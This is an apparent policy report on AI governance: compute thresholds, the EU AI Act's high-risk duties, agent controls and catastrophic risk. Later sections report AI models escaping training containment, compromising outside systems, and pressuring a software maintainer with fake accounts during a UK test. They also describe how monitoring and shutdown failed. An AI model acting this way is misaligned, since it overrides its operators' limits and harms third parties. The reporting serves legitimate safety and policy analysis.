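Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to be useful. Part of the evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

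These comparisons use parameter counts, however, while a compute threshold counts operations. BLOOM has far more parameters than Llama 3 8B but was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which by the 6ND formula gives roughly 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much. Falcon supports Hooker's argument better, since it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times Llama's total, and still performed worse than Llama.

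Hooker also shows that a compute threshold alone leaves much undefined. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and lawmakers hadn't specified whether to count the rest. It is also unclear how to count compute when several modest models work together as one system, or when one company publishes a half-finished model and another continues training it. And two models trained with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests.

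Biology is the hardest case for a threshold. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend much more on data quality. A threshold set for general-purpose models therefore offers little protection against a specialised tool that helps someone design a pathogen. Even the Executive Order's separate threshold for biological models, 10²³ operations, worked badly. According to Hooker, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but seemed no riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also have avoided the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

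Frazier and Reddie (2025) also object, arguing in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that regulators should look at how people use a model and what data went into it. They compare a big pickup truck driven carefully at 10 mph with a fleet of small Fiats that teenagers drive at 90. They are surely right about biased hiring or bad medical advice, and Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should not involve compute. But the comparison only works if the driver can brake. If the fear is that nobody will be able to stop a model, its ability matters a great deal, whatever its owner meant to use it for.

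### What has changed since 2024

Heim and Koessler wrote just before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, as did Hooker. That model worked through a long chain of reasoning before answering, which has since become normal. Such reasoning improves results by using compute at inference, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found nothing about inference in the EU's threshold, the revoked American threshold or Britain's voluntary code.

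Adding inference compute to the total wouldn't solve the problem. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Suppose someone has it attempt a hard problem 10,000 times, writing 10,000 tokens at each attempt, and keeps the best answer. This would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of the model's training compute. It might make a real difference to the answer, but it would be too small an addition to matter for any threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a combined threshold would depend on both the model and how someone uses it, so the same model could be above the threshold one day and below it the next.

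Extra inference compute has limits. The same paper notes that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it well, because getting past each plateau takes skilled research. Running a strong model for millions of users, or running thousands of copies as researchers that work nonstop, still takes a lot of chips. The Executive Order's separate reporting rule for large computing clusters would have covered those chips whether they were used for training or inference.

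Post-training raises a similar difficulty. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold, would perform like one trained with 10²⁶. They still recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. A recital to the EU's AI Act, however, includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data in the count. That looks like the better choice now that developers put much more work into training models to reason.

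Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer has a large "teacher" model produce answers and trains a smaller "student" on them, so the student picks up much of the teacher's ability for far less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models may keep a capable model below a threshold. The EU's recital covers the compute that generates the training data, but doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

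Heim and Koessler expected post-training to help the largest models at least as much as the others, so a model would rarely outperform rivals with many times its training compute. If they are right, compute can be used to rank models built at about the same time, and a threshold is reasonably good at finding the developers most likely to produce something unprecedented, which is what matters most for loss of control. A threshold is much worse at marking a fixed level of danger, because 10²⁵ FLOP now produces a far more capable model than it did in 2023.

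### How quickly a threshold decays

Suppose that 10²⁶ FLOP is just enough to train a model with some dangerous ability, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After four years, a developer could train a model with that ability using about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about an eighth of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

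The threefold rate is an assumption, and the true rate probably differs a good deal between abilities. The table shows how much depends on this rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After two years | After four years | Time to fall below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.4 years |

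Cheaper chips further lower the cost of training a model with the same ability. On Heim and Koessler's prices, the original training run cost about $70 million. If better methods cut the computing power needed to a third each year, and computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the rate they cite, the same ability would cost roughly $230,000 four years later. That would extend access from the few dozen companies that can afford $70 million to a great many groups, including some criminal ones.

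The price of using AI can fall because chips get cheaper or because a developer distills a large model into a small one, even if nobody has learned to train the large model with less compute. Using the yearly fall in prices in the calculation above could therefore make a threshold seem to decay much faster than it does.

### How soon could anyone download it?

A limit on frontier training might still be worthwhile if it delayed the spread of dangerous abilities long enough. If the limit covers only the leading closed developers, the time open-weight models take to catch up with theirs gives a rough idea of the delay.

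Suppose the best open-weight model is six months behind the best closed one, and governments freeze training only at the leading closed developers. If the other developers keep up their pace, then six months later anyone could download a model as good as the best closed one. For abilities that already exist, such a limit gives governments only as much time as the other developers need to catch up. A year-long safety review would end well after an equivalent open-weight model had appeared.

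The real delay might be longer. Leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap to the frontier is wider than the gap between products. Followers also copy leaders' methods and train on their models' outputs, so they would probably slow down if the leaders stopped.

If the limit applied to all developers, including those who release open-weight models, the delay would depend mostly on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it fell threefold each year, an ability that now needs ten times the permitted compute could be developed within the limit after about 2.1 years, and one that needs a hundred times after about 4.2 years. These delays are much longer than a few months, but they assume that every developer complies. Preventing the ability permanently would require continuing to lower the limit.

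### Testing for capability instead

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that identifies dangerous AI systems by their capabilities instead of their training compute. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. The bill has not become law.

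These definitions are much closer to what people fear than any count of FLOP. They would cover small distilled models as well as large ones, and wouldn't go out of date as training became more efficient. But they are very broad. Today's frontier models can deceive people and match or exceed most humans at a wide range of intellectual work, so a literal reading might ban products that millions of people already use.

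Timing is the greater difficulty, because a developer can calculate training compute in advance but can only test a model once it exists. Hooker's review found that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale. Under the bill, a person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, yet nobody could know for certain beforehand whether a training run would produce an illegal model. A test at the end of training may also come too late for a model that might escape control or be stolen.

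Testing a model at intervals during training would help. Sanders and Casar want a new federal agency to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". But testers can miss an ability that better prompting or a little fine-tuning would bring out, so Heim and Koessler recommend using such techniques in the tests.

The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until the agency had rules in place, and require developers to submit plans before starting. The agency would have to decide which projects count as advanced before there was any model to test. It could ask about a developer's methods, data or budget, but planned training compute would probably be the easiest figure to check.

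## How does governance of deployed applications work?

Regulators of deployed applications look at what people use an AI system for and how much harm it could do in that use. They can do this without knowing how much compute was used to train the system. A language model that suggests a bad name for a bicycle shop does little harm, but the same model could unfairly keep people out of jobs if it ranked applicants for a supermarket chain.

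*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) separates the severity of a model's problem from the risk it poses. A model that readily manipulates people has a severe problem, and testers can discover it without knowing who will use the model. But the risk depends on the application, and such a model is far more dangerous in a counselling service for teenagers than in a program that sorts invoices.

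Pinacho-Davidson wants auditors to concentrate on applications because their harms are observable and often measurable, and a known organisation is accountable for them under a known legal system. Applications are also more practical to audit, since a firm that rents a model over the internet usually can't inspect the model or question the people who trained it, but can test its own product.

Product-safety law has long worked in a similar way. It sorts products or uses by the harm they could do and places duties on the companies that supply and operate them. Those companies must monitor how a product performs and fix or withdraw it if it proves harmful. Anyone injured by the product can claim compensation, usually under a separate law. The EU's AI Act applies this method to AI in great detail.

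### Which uses count as high-risk?

According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ninth ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent. High-risk uses are legal but subject to strict duties. Chatbots and image generators mainly have to disclose that AI is involved, and most other software has no new duties.

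A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside safety check. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarified that a component that only adds convenience or efficiency doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

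A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and sorting CVs. Even then, it may be exempt if it does a narrow task with no real influence on the decision. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance exempts software that schedules interviews or copies CVs into a searchable database. A tool that gives recruiters their "top 5 candidates" is high-risk even if they are free to ignore the list, because in practice they will rely on it. A tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs falls outside the category.

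The provider initially decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption. It must write down its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see, and register the system.

### A CV-screening tool from design to fault

Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk duties will apply, a Dutch software company starts selling German retailers a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs.

The software company is the provider, so it does most of the early work. It must set up a risk-management process in which it lists the ways the tool could harm applicants, reduces those risks, tests the result, and repeats these steps for as long as the tool is on the market. A tool trained on past hiring decisions could copy the prejudices of past managers, so the company must also use relevant, representative data and check it for bias.

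To check for bias against disabled applicants, a company needs to know which applicants are disabled, but data-protection law restricts the use of that information. The 2026 amendment lets the company use it if other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be enough. The company must protect the information and delete it after correcting the bias.

The company must also build the tool to log its activity automatically and to let a recruiter understand a score, overrule it or stop the tool. If the tool runs on another firm's language model, the two firms must agree in writing on what information and technical access the model's developer will supply.

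Before the launch, the software company must check for itself that its CV tool meets all these requirements, a step the Act calls a conformity assessment. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, so a CV tool can go on sale without any independent test. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

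Each retailer is a deployer. It must provide human oversight and tell applicants about the tool. According to the European Commission, it must also follow the instructions, check that any data it feeds in is suitable, monitor the results and keep the logs for at least six months. An ordinary retailer doesn't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the tool, but a public authority would. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, adds that this duty also applies to anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices.

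Now suppose the tool has learned to mark down applicants with career gaps, and so rejects many women who took time off to raise children. It shortlists 30% of men and 18% of women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.6. Regulators in the United States have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

A small retailer with 20 male and 20 female applicants might not notice, because it would shortlist on average six men and three or four women, a difference that could easily be luck. Across fifty such retailers, the totals would be about 300 men and 180 women, a difference too large to plausibly be luck.

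The software company is better placed to see the pattern. Under the Act's text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, providers such as this one must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from their customers. This will be harder for sensitive traits such as disability or ethnic origin. A company that uses such data to look for bias is not allowed to give other parties access to it, so retailers apparently couldn't send the software company their applicants' disability records.

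A retailer that has reason to think the tool is risky even when used as instructed must stop using it and inform both the software company and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces product rules. The software company must correct the tool, disable it, or withdraw it from the market. If the tool has breached anti-discrimination law, the company will probably also have to report a serious incident. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Post-Market Monitoring Guide* (2026) puts the reporting deadline at 15 days in most cases, ten after a death, and two for widespread or severe incidents. The authority then has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* text.

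If the same company or corporate group made both the CV tool and its underlying model, the EU's AI Office supervises the software company. Otherwise a national authority does. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online summary, puts the maximum fine for most breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It adds that people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation and complain to an authority. A fine doesn't compensate a rejected applicant, who would have to sue under discrimination law, probably without knowing how the tool had scored anyone else.

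### Why the EU postponed the duties

The high-risk duties were due to apply to CV tools from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament's timeline dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May 2026, but the regulation records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signing on 8 July.

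The main problem was a lack of technical standards. The Act requires "sufficiently representative" data, for instance, but a software company needs to know how to test whether its data qualifies. Standards are supposed to supply such details, and authorities presume that a company following an official standard complies with the requirements it covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, but the others were still unfinished.

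The regulation also cites delays in setting up national authorities as a cause. Without these authorities, companies in some countries would have had duties but no regulator to oversee compliance.

Systems launched before the postponed deadline of 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly. If the Dutch company launched its tool before then, it could even keep selling new copies under the exemption. This gives companies a reason to launch early, though most software changes so often that many will probably lose the exemption within a few years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

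Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only give the EU more time. Someone who supports the duties could instead object to the delay, because job applicants must wait another sixteen months for the duties to apply.

### Sector regulators, American states and the courts

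Regulators oversaw many AI applications before there were any laws specifically about AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that works as a medical device, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. It has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, and then update the software within that plan without a new application. This suits AI better than a single approval of a finished product, because manufacturers often retrain their models.

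The United States has no equivalent of the EU's high-risk regime, so states and cities have written their own rules. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for race and sex bias each year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers about its use.

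The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't override a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

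Consumer-protection law can apply to AI without mentioning it, because it forbids companies to deceive customers or treat them unfairly. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. The Commission alleged that the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers, disproportionately women and people of colour, as shoplifters.

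State governments are now using similar arguments against an AI developer. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A court could order changes to ChatGPT without deciding how much compute OpenAI may use or what it may train next.

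Private lawsuits can reach suppliers too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant is suing the maker of the screening software rather than the employers who used it. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, software companies will have a much stronger reason to check their products for bias before their customers do.

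The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. People will be able to claim compensation for death, physical or psychological injury, damaged property and lost data caused by a defective AI system. Discrimination alone doesn't qualify, so the directive would not help the women the CV tool rejected.

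### How organisations control their own AI agents

An AI agent produces text and also takes actions, such as sending emails or issuing refunds. The law leaves most daily control of agents to the organisations that run them.

*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) describes how an ordinary customer-service agent can go wrong even if the underlying model follows its instructions perfectly. The agent receives a complaint, looks up the company's policy, opens a case and drafts a reply. But the policy may be out of date, or the agent may have access to records that the employee using it isn't allowed to see. It may also skip an approval step, and the logs may be too patchy for anyone to work out what happened.

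Sure proposes building the controls into each step of the agent's work. For example, a company might let an agent that handles refunds read a customer's orders but not other customers' records, and issue refunds of up to €50 on its own. Larger refunds would need an employee's approval. The payment system itself should enforce that limit, because a cleverly worded complaint might cause the agent to ignore a limit set only in its prompt.

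The company would also log each action, who approved it, if anyone, and the documents the agent used. Monitoring software could raise an alarm if refunds suddenly tripled. An employee would need a way to stop the agent at once, for example by revoking its credentials, and to reverse its actions where possible. The company can cancel a pending payment but can't unsend an email.

These are standard precautions in computer security, and they apply whatever model the agent uses. They also fit the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, under which organisations govern, map, measure and manage their risks. But Sure proposes a design for large companies without testing it, so it provides no evidence of how many failures the controls would prevent. Approval steps are probably the weakest part, because an employee who has approved two hundred sensible refunds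 in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

### Is there evidence that these rules reduce harm?

There is surprisingly little. Nobody can yet measure the effect of the EU's high-risk duties, because they don't apply yet.

New York's hiring law has been in force for longer. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether their software is covered, and those that decide it isn't need not publish anything. An outsider therefore can't distinguish an employer that doesn't use such a tool from one that is hiding it. The study also didn't measure whether employers treated applicants any more fairly.

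The EU's rules may do better because a provider that claims an exemption has to register its system. But they give the same kind of discretion to companies that would rather not be covered.

Human oversight has been studied more, and the results are discouraging. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. They tend to defer to the software, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. The Commission's employment guidance recognises the problem, with examples including a ride-hailing company where humans formally oversee drivers' pay, but in practice the algorithm sets it and appeals rarely change anything.

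Enforcement can at least stop a particular harmful use, though often late. Rite Aid used its facial-recognition system from 2012 to 2020. The order came in 2023 and protected future customers from the same mistake.

Supporters can point to aviation, where decades of certification, accident investigation and compulsory repairs have made flying very safe. This is reasonable evidence that the general method can work. But a plane crash is obvious and investigators usually find the cause, whereas a woman rejected by a CV-screening tool may never learn that anything went wrong. Medical AI is probably closer to aviation in this respect, since a hospital can compare a diagnosis with what later happens to the patient.

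### What the method takes for granted

Application governance needs someone to hold responsible. The Dutch company has to put its name on the CV tool, and the retailers have premises an inspector can visit. If the company goes bankrupt, the retailers can still switch the tool off. It is much harder to impose duties on an anonymous person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, because the authorities may not know that the person exists.

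The use also has to be limited enough to classify. A CV tool has one purpose, which its provider declares in advance. But a recruiter might instead paste 200 CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best ten. Under the Act, a business that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of the Dutch company. The chatbot's developer must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but the recruiter probably doesn't know that it applies. The problem is greater with a general-purpose agent, which might screen applicants and write software on the same day.

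Finally, someone has to notice the harm while there is still time to correct it. In the example, the fifty retailers would have shortlisted about 120 more women if they had shortlisted women at the same rate as men. Monitoring works here because one rejected application does limited damage, the pattern becomes clear as rejections add up, and the retailers can reconsider the women they turned away.

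## Could rules on deployed applications prevent an existential catastrophe?

Sastry and colleagues expect any system for governing frontier AI to include rules on deployed applications, but they don't think such rules alone can prevent the most severe harms. Their argument combines several claims about AI models, and a critic might accept only some of them.

### Finding every copy

Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a frontier model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. It is therefore very hard to know which of the world's computers are running one. Some developers publish their models' weights. If a developer keeps them secret, a hacker or an employee may steal them and sell them to a criminal gang or a foreign government that has little fear of fines.

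For most harms, the authorities don't need to find every copy of a model. Suppose 10,000 organisations each run one copy and inspectors control all but ten. If the harm is unfair hiring, the inspectors have almost solved the problem, because the total harm is roughly proportional to the number of uncontrolled copies.

Now suppose that the model can help people design a pandemic pathogen, and that each uncontrolled copy has a 1% chance per year of leading to a pandemic. The chance of at least one pandemic in a year is then

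1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a level of enforcement that an employment regulator would consider excellent could be far too low when a single copy is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Small uses with large effects

Sastry and colleagues argue that a model's effects can spread far beyond the place where someone uses it. A regulator that watched only the deployments that look most dangerous, such as a model that helps run a power grid or one with hundreds of millions of users, might save effort but could miss harm that starts elsewhere. One user could obtain the design of a new pathogen in a private conversation and post it online. A model could write a computer virus that spreads across the internet. Future models might also pursue goals that nobody gave them and copy themselves from one network to the next.

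There is now more evidence for this in the case of cyberattacks than when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A customer testing its own network would be using the same ability as a customer attacking someone else's. Classifying systems by their intended purpose, as the EU's AI Act mostly does, captures little of that danger.

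### When correction comes too late

Application governance depends heavily on correcting mistakes, as the software company and its retailers could do with the CV-screening tool. Sastry and colleagues note that harm from AI misuse may be hard or impossible to reverse.

Liability also works badly for very large harms. A company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a twentieth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it much less reason to be careful than the damage would justify.

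However, a regulator can require approval before a product is sold, as the FDA does with many medical devices. If a model only ever ran inside approved products, a good enough check before launch could prevent even irreversible harm. The argument for going beyond application rules therefore can't rest on irreversibility alone. It must also show either that copies of the model will run outside approved products or that the danger will start before there is a product to approve.

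Sastry and colleagues think an AI model could cause serious harm before deployment, while only the developer's own staff are using it. They see a similar problem in vaccine development. An agency that approves vaccines protects the people who receive them, but it doesn't stop a virus from escaping from a laboratory where scientists are developing a vaccine, so laboratories have to follow separate safety rules. The risk from an AI model may even be greater before deployment, because an insecure company might leave its private code and the model's own weights within the model's reach.

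### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got past its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), which quotes the company's report. The model was doing a search task in which it had to identify a person from biographical clues, and it was supposed to work offline with a stored copy of the web.

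OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody halted the training by hand until two and a half hours later, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI gave up on the model involved and planned a new training run. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

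OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. In July, its models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI also accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, a point very close to the one Sastry and colleagues had made.

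Rules on deployed applications would not have helped in September, because OpenAI had not put the model into any application. The model had no customers and was not being used to make decisions about job applicants or patients, which could have triggered a rule.

Today's chip rules wouldn't have helped either. American export controls don't restrict an American company that trains a model at home. If developers had to report large clusters, the government would have learned little, since it surely knew already that OpenAI was training something. A low enough cap on training compute might have prevented the model from existing, but the United States has no such cap. A shortage of chips could even have made matters worse, because a developer short of chips might be tempted to monitor less. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring needs about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors.

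The company's network restrictions and automatic shutdown failed. The most direct remedy would be a rule on how developers contain and monitor models during training. OpenAI seems to want something like this. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

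But these are one company's policies, and it can change them. No regulator ordered the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the federal government's review of new models as voluntary.

### The British security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In its cybersecurity tests, it gives the models a lot of freedom, including access to the open internet, and turns off some of their safety filters. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

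UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute gave several models the same cybersecurity challenge, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, about 8%, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

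The people who set up the test may be partly to blame. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol model took two of the unsanctioned actions, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. The institute thinks this may have contributed to the incident.

Clearer instructions might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to judge a model's safety from what it says about right and wrong.

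A chip rule would have been nearly useless here. Running a finished model 122 times takes very little compute, and the customer was a British government body, which would pass any identity check. As in the OpenAI case, only a chip rule strict enough to stop someone from training the model could have made a difference.

Application governance does rather better, at least as a method. The institute was running an agent, much as a company does when it uses one to answer customers. The precautions Sure recommends for such a company, including narrow permissions and constant monitoring, would have reduced the danger. The institute has since improved its test isolation and monitoring. But laws written for hiring tools and medical devices do not cover security tests, so they would not have required any of these measures.

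### How much do the incidents prove?

Both incidents happened outside any commercial product, so they support the claim that danger can arise before an application exists. They also fall outside Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment, because neither model was doing a company's ordinary work. Models may be less safe at this stage than later because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, they may not yet have completed their safety training.

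This weakens one argument for focusing mainly on how AI is used. Frazier and Reddie wrote in 2025 that a low-compute system in a sensitive field may do more harm than a high-compute model "confined to a research lab". That may well be true while the model stays confined, but OpenAI's model did not stay confined in September.

Still, neither incident came close to a catastrophe. People noticed and stopped both, and there is no report of lasting damage. The incidents show that models sometimes act against their developers' intentions and that containment can fail, but not that people would be unable to recover from a worse failure. A more capable model could presumably do more in two and a half hours than this one did, but people disagree about how much more.

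### Does harm come from the model or its surroundings?

Some critics of AI safety policy think it pays too much attention to models. They argue that harm arises in "sociotechnical systems" (combinations of technology, people and organisations) and that governments should act on the whole system. One of their examples is Hurricane Katrina, when the levees of New Orleans broke. The number of deaths also depended on decaying infrastructure and weakened public services, so a city that only rebuilt its levees would remain in danger.

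These critics distinguish a hazard, which could lead to harm, from the harm itself. Safety researchers often start with a hazard, such as a model's ability to write malware, and then work out what harm might follow, so most of the remedies they find involve changing the model. The critics would rather start with the harm and look for everything that contributes to it. For fake sexual images, that might include the model that makes them, the websites that host them, and the schools and police forces that deal with complaints.

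The critics also doubt that developers can manage these risks alone. People use products in ways nobody planned, and a chatbot's safeguards may work in a short exchange but fail in a conversation that lasts weeks. Developers know a lot about their models but may know very little about, say, eating disorders, and they have commercial reasons to conclude that their products are safe. The critics therefore want outside experts to take part in decisions about risk. They want companies that deploy AI to assess particular uses and leave large systemic risks to others.

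Much of this is also true of catastrophes. A pathogen's design kills nobody until someone makes the pathogen. A company that synthesises DNA can refuse a suspicious order, and a law requiring such companies to check their customers might save more lives than a rule about models or chips.

The sociotechnical approach does not rule out intervening on the model, since the model is also part of the system. If a harm would spread too quickly for anyone to respond, early intervention may be the only kind that works. The critics' preference for reducing actual harms over possible ones also gives little guidance about human extinction, which has never happened and which nobody could study afterwards.

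The approach is perhaps most useful inside the AI companies. OpenAI's monitoring software worked in September and an employee responded quickly, yet the training run went on for hours. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that weakness. Similarly, the British incident involved a badly behaved model, unclear instructions and a test with few restrictions. A regulator who took the critics seriously would inspect a developer's staff, procedures and security long before the developer had a product to sell. This would regulate development, though it would have little to do with chips.

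### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for acting downstream. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations needed time to adopt them. They expect AI to spread in a similar way, which would give society time to adapt.

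"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. It gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a fake email to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The email provider has more information, because it can see where the message comes from and how many other people have received it, so it is better placed to stop the attack. For more serious threats, the same reasoning supports fixing software flaws faster and preparing better for pandemics.

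Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restrictions make society more fragile. The knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so a policy of restriction fails as soon as one developer ignores it. A society that had relied on it would then have few other defences. The policy would also have concentrated power in a handful of companies, and a flaw in one company's model could affect everybody.

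On loss of control, they expect organisations to be reluctant to hand important decisions to unreliable systems. They would rely on familiar methods from engineering and computer security, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs and including ways to shut it down.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they still think human and organisational change will largely determine how soon AI affects the world. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

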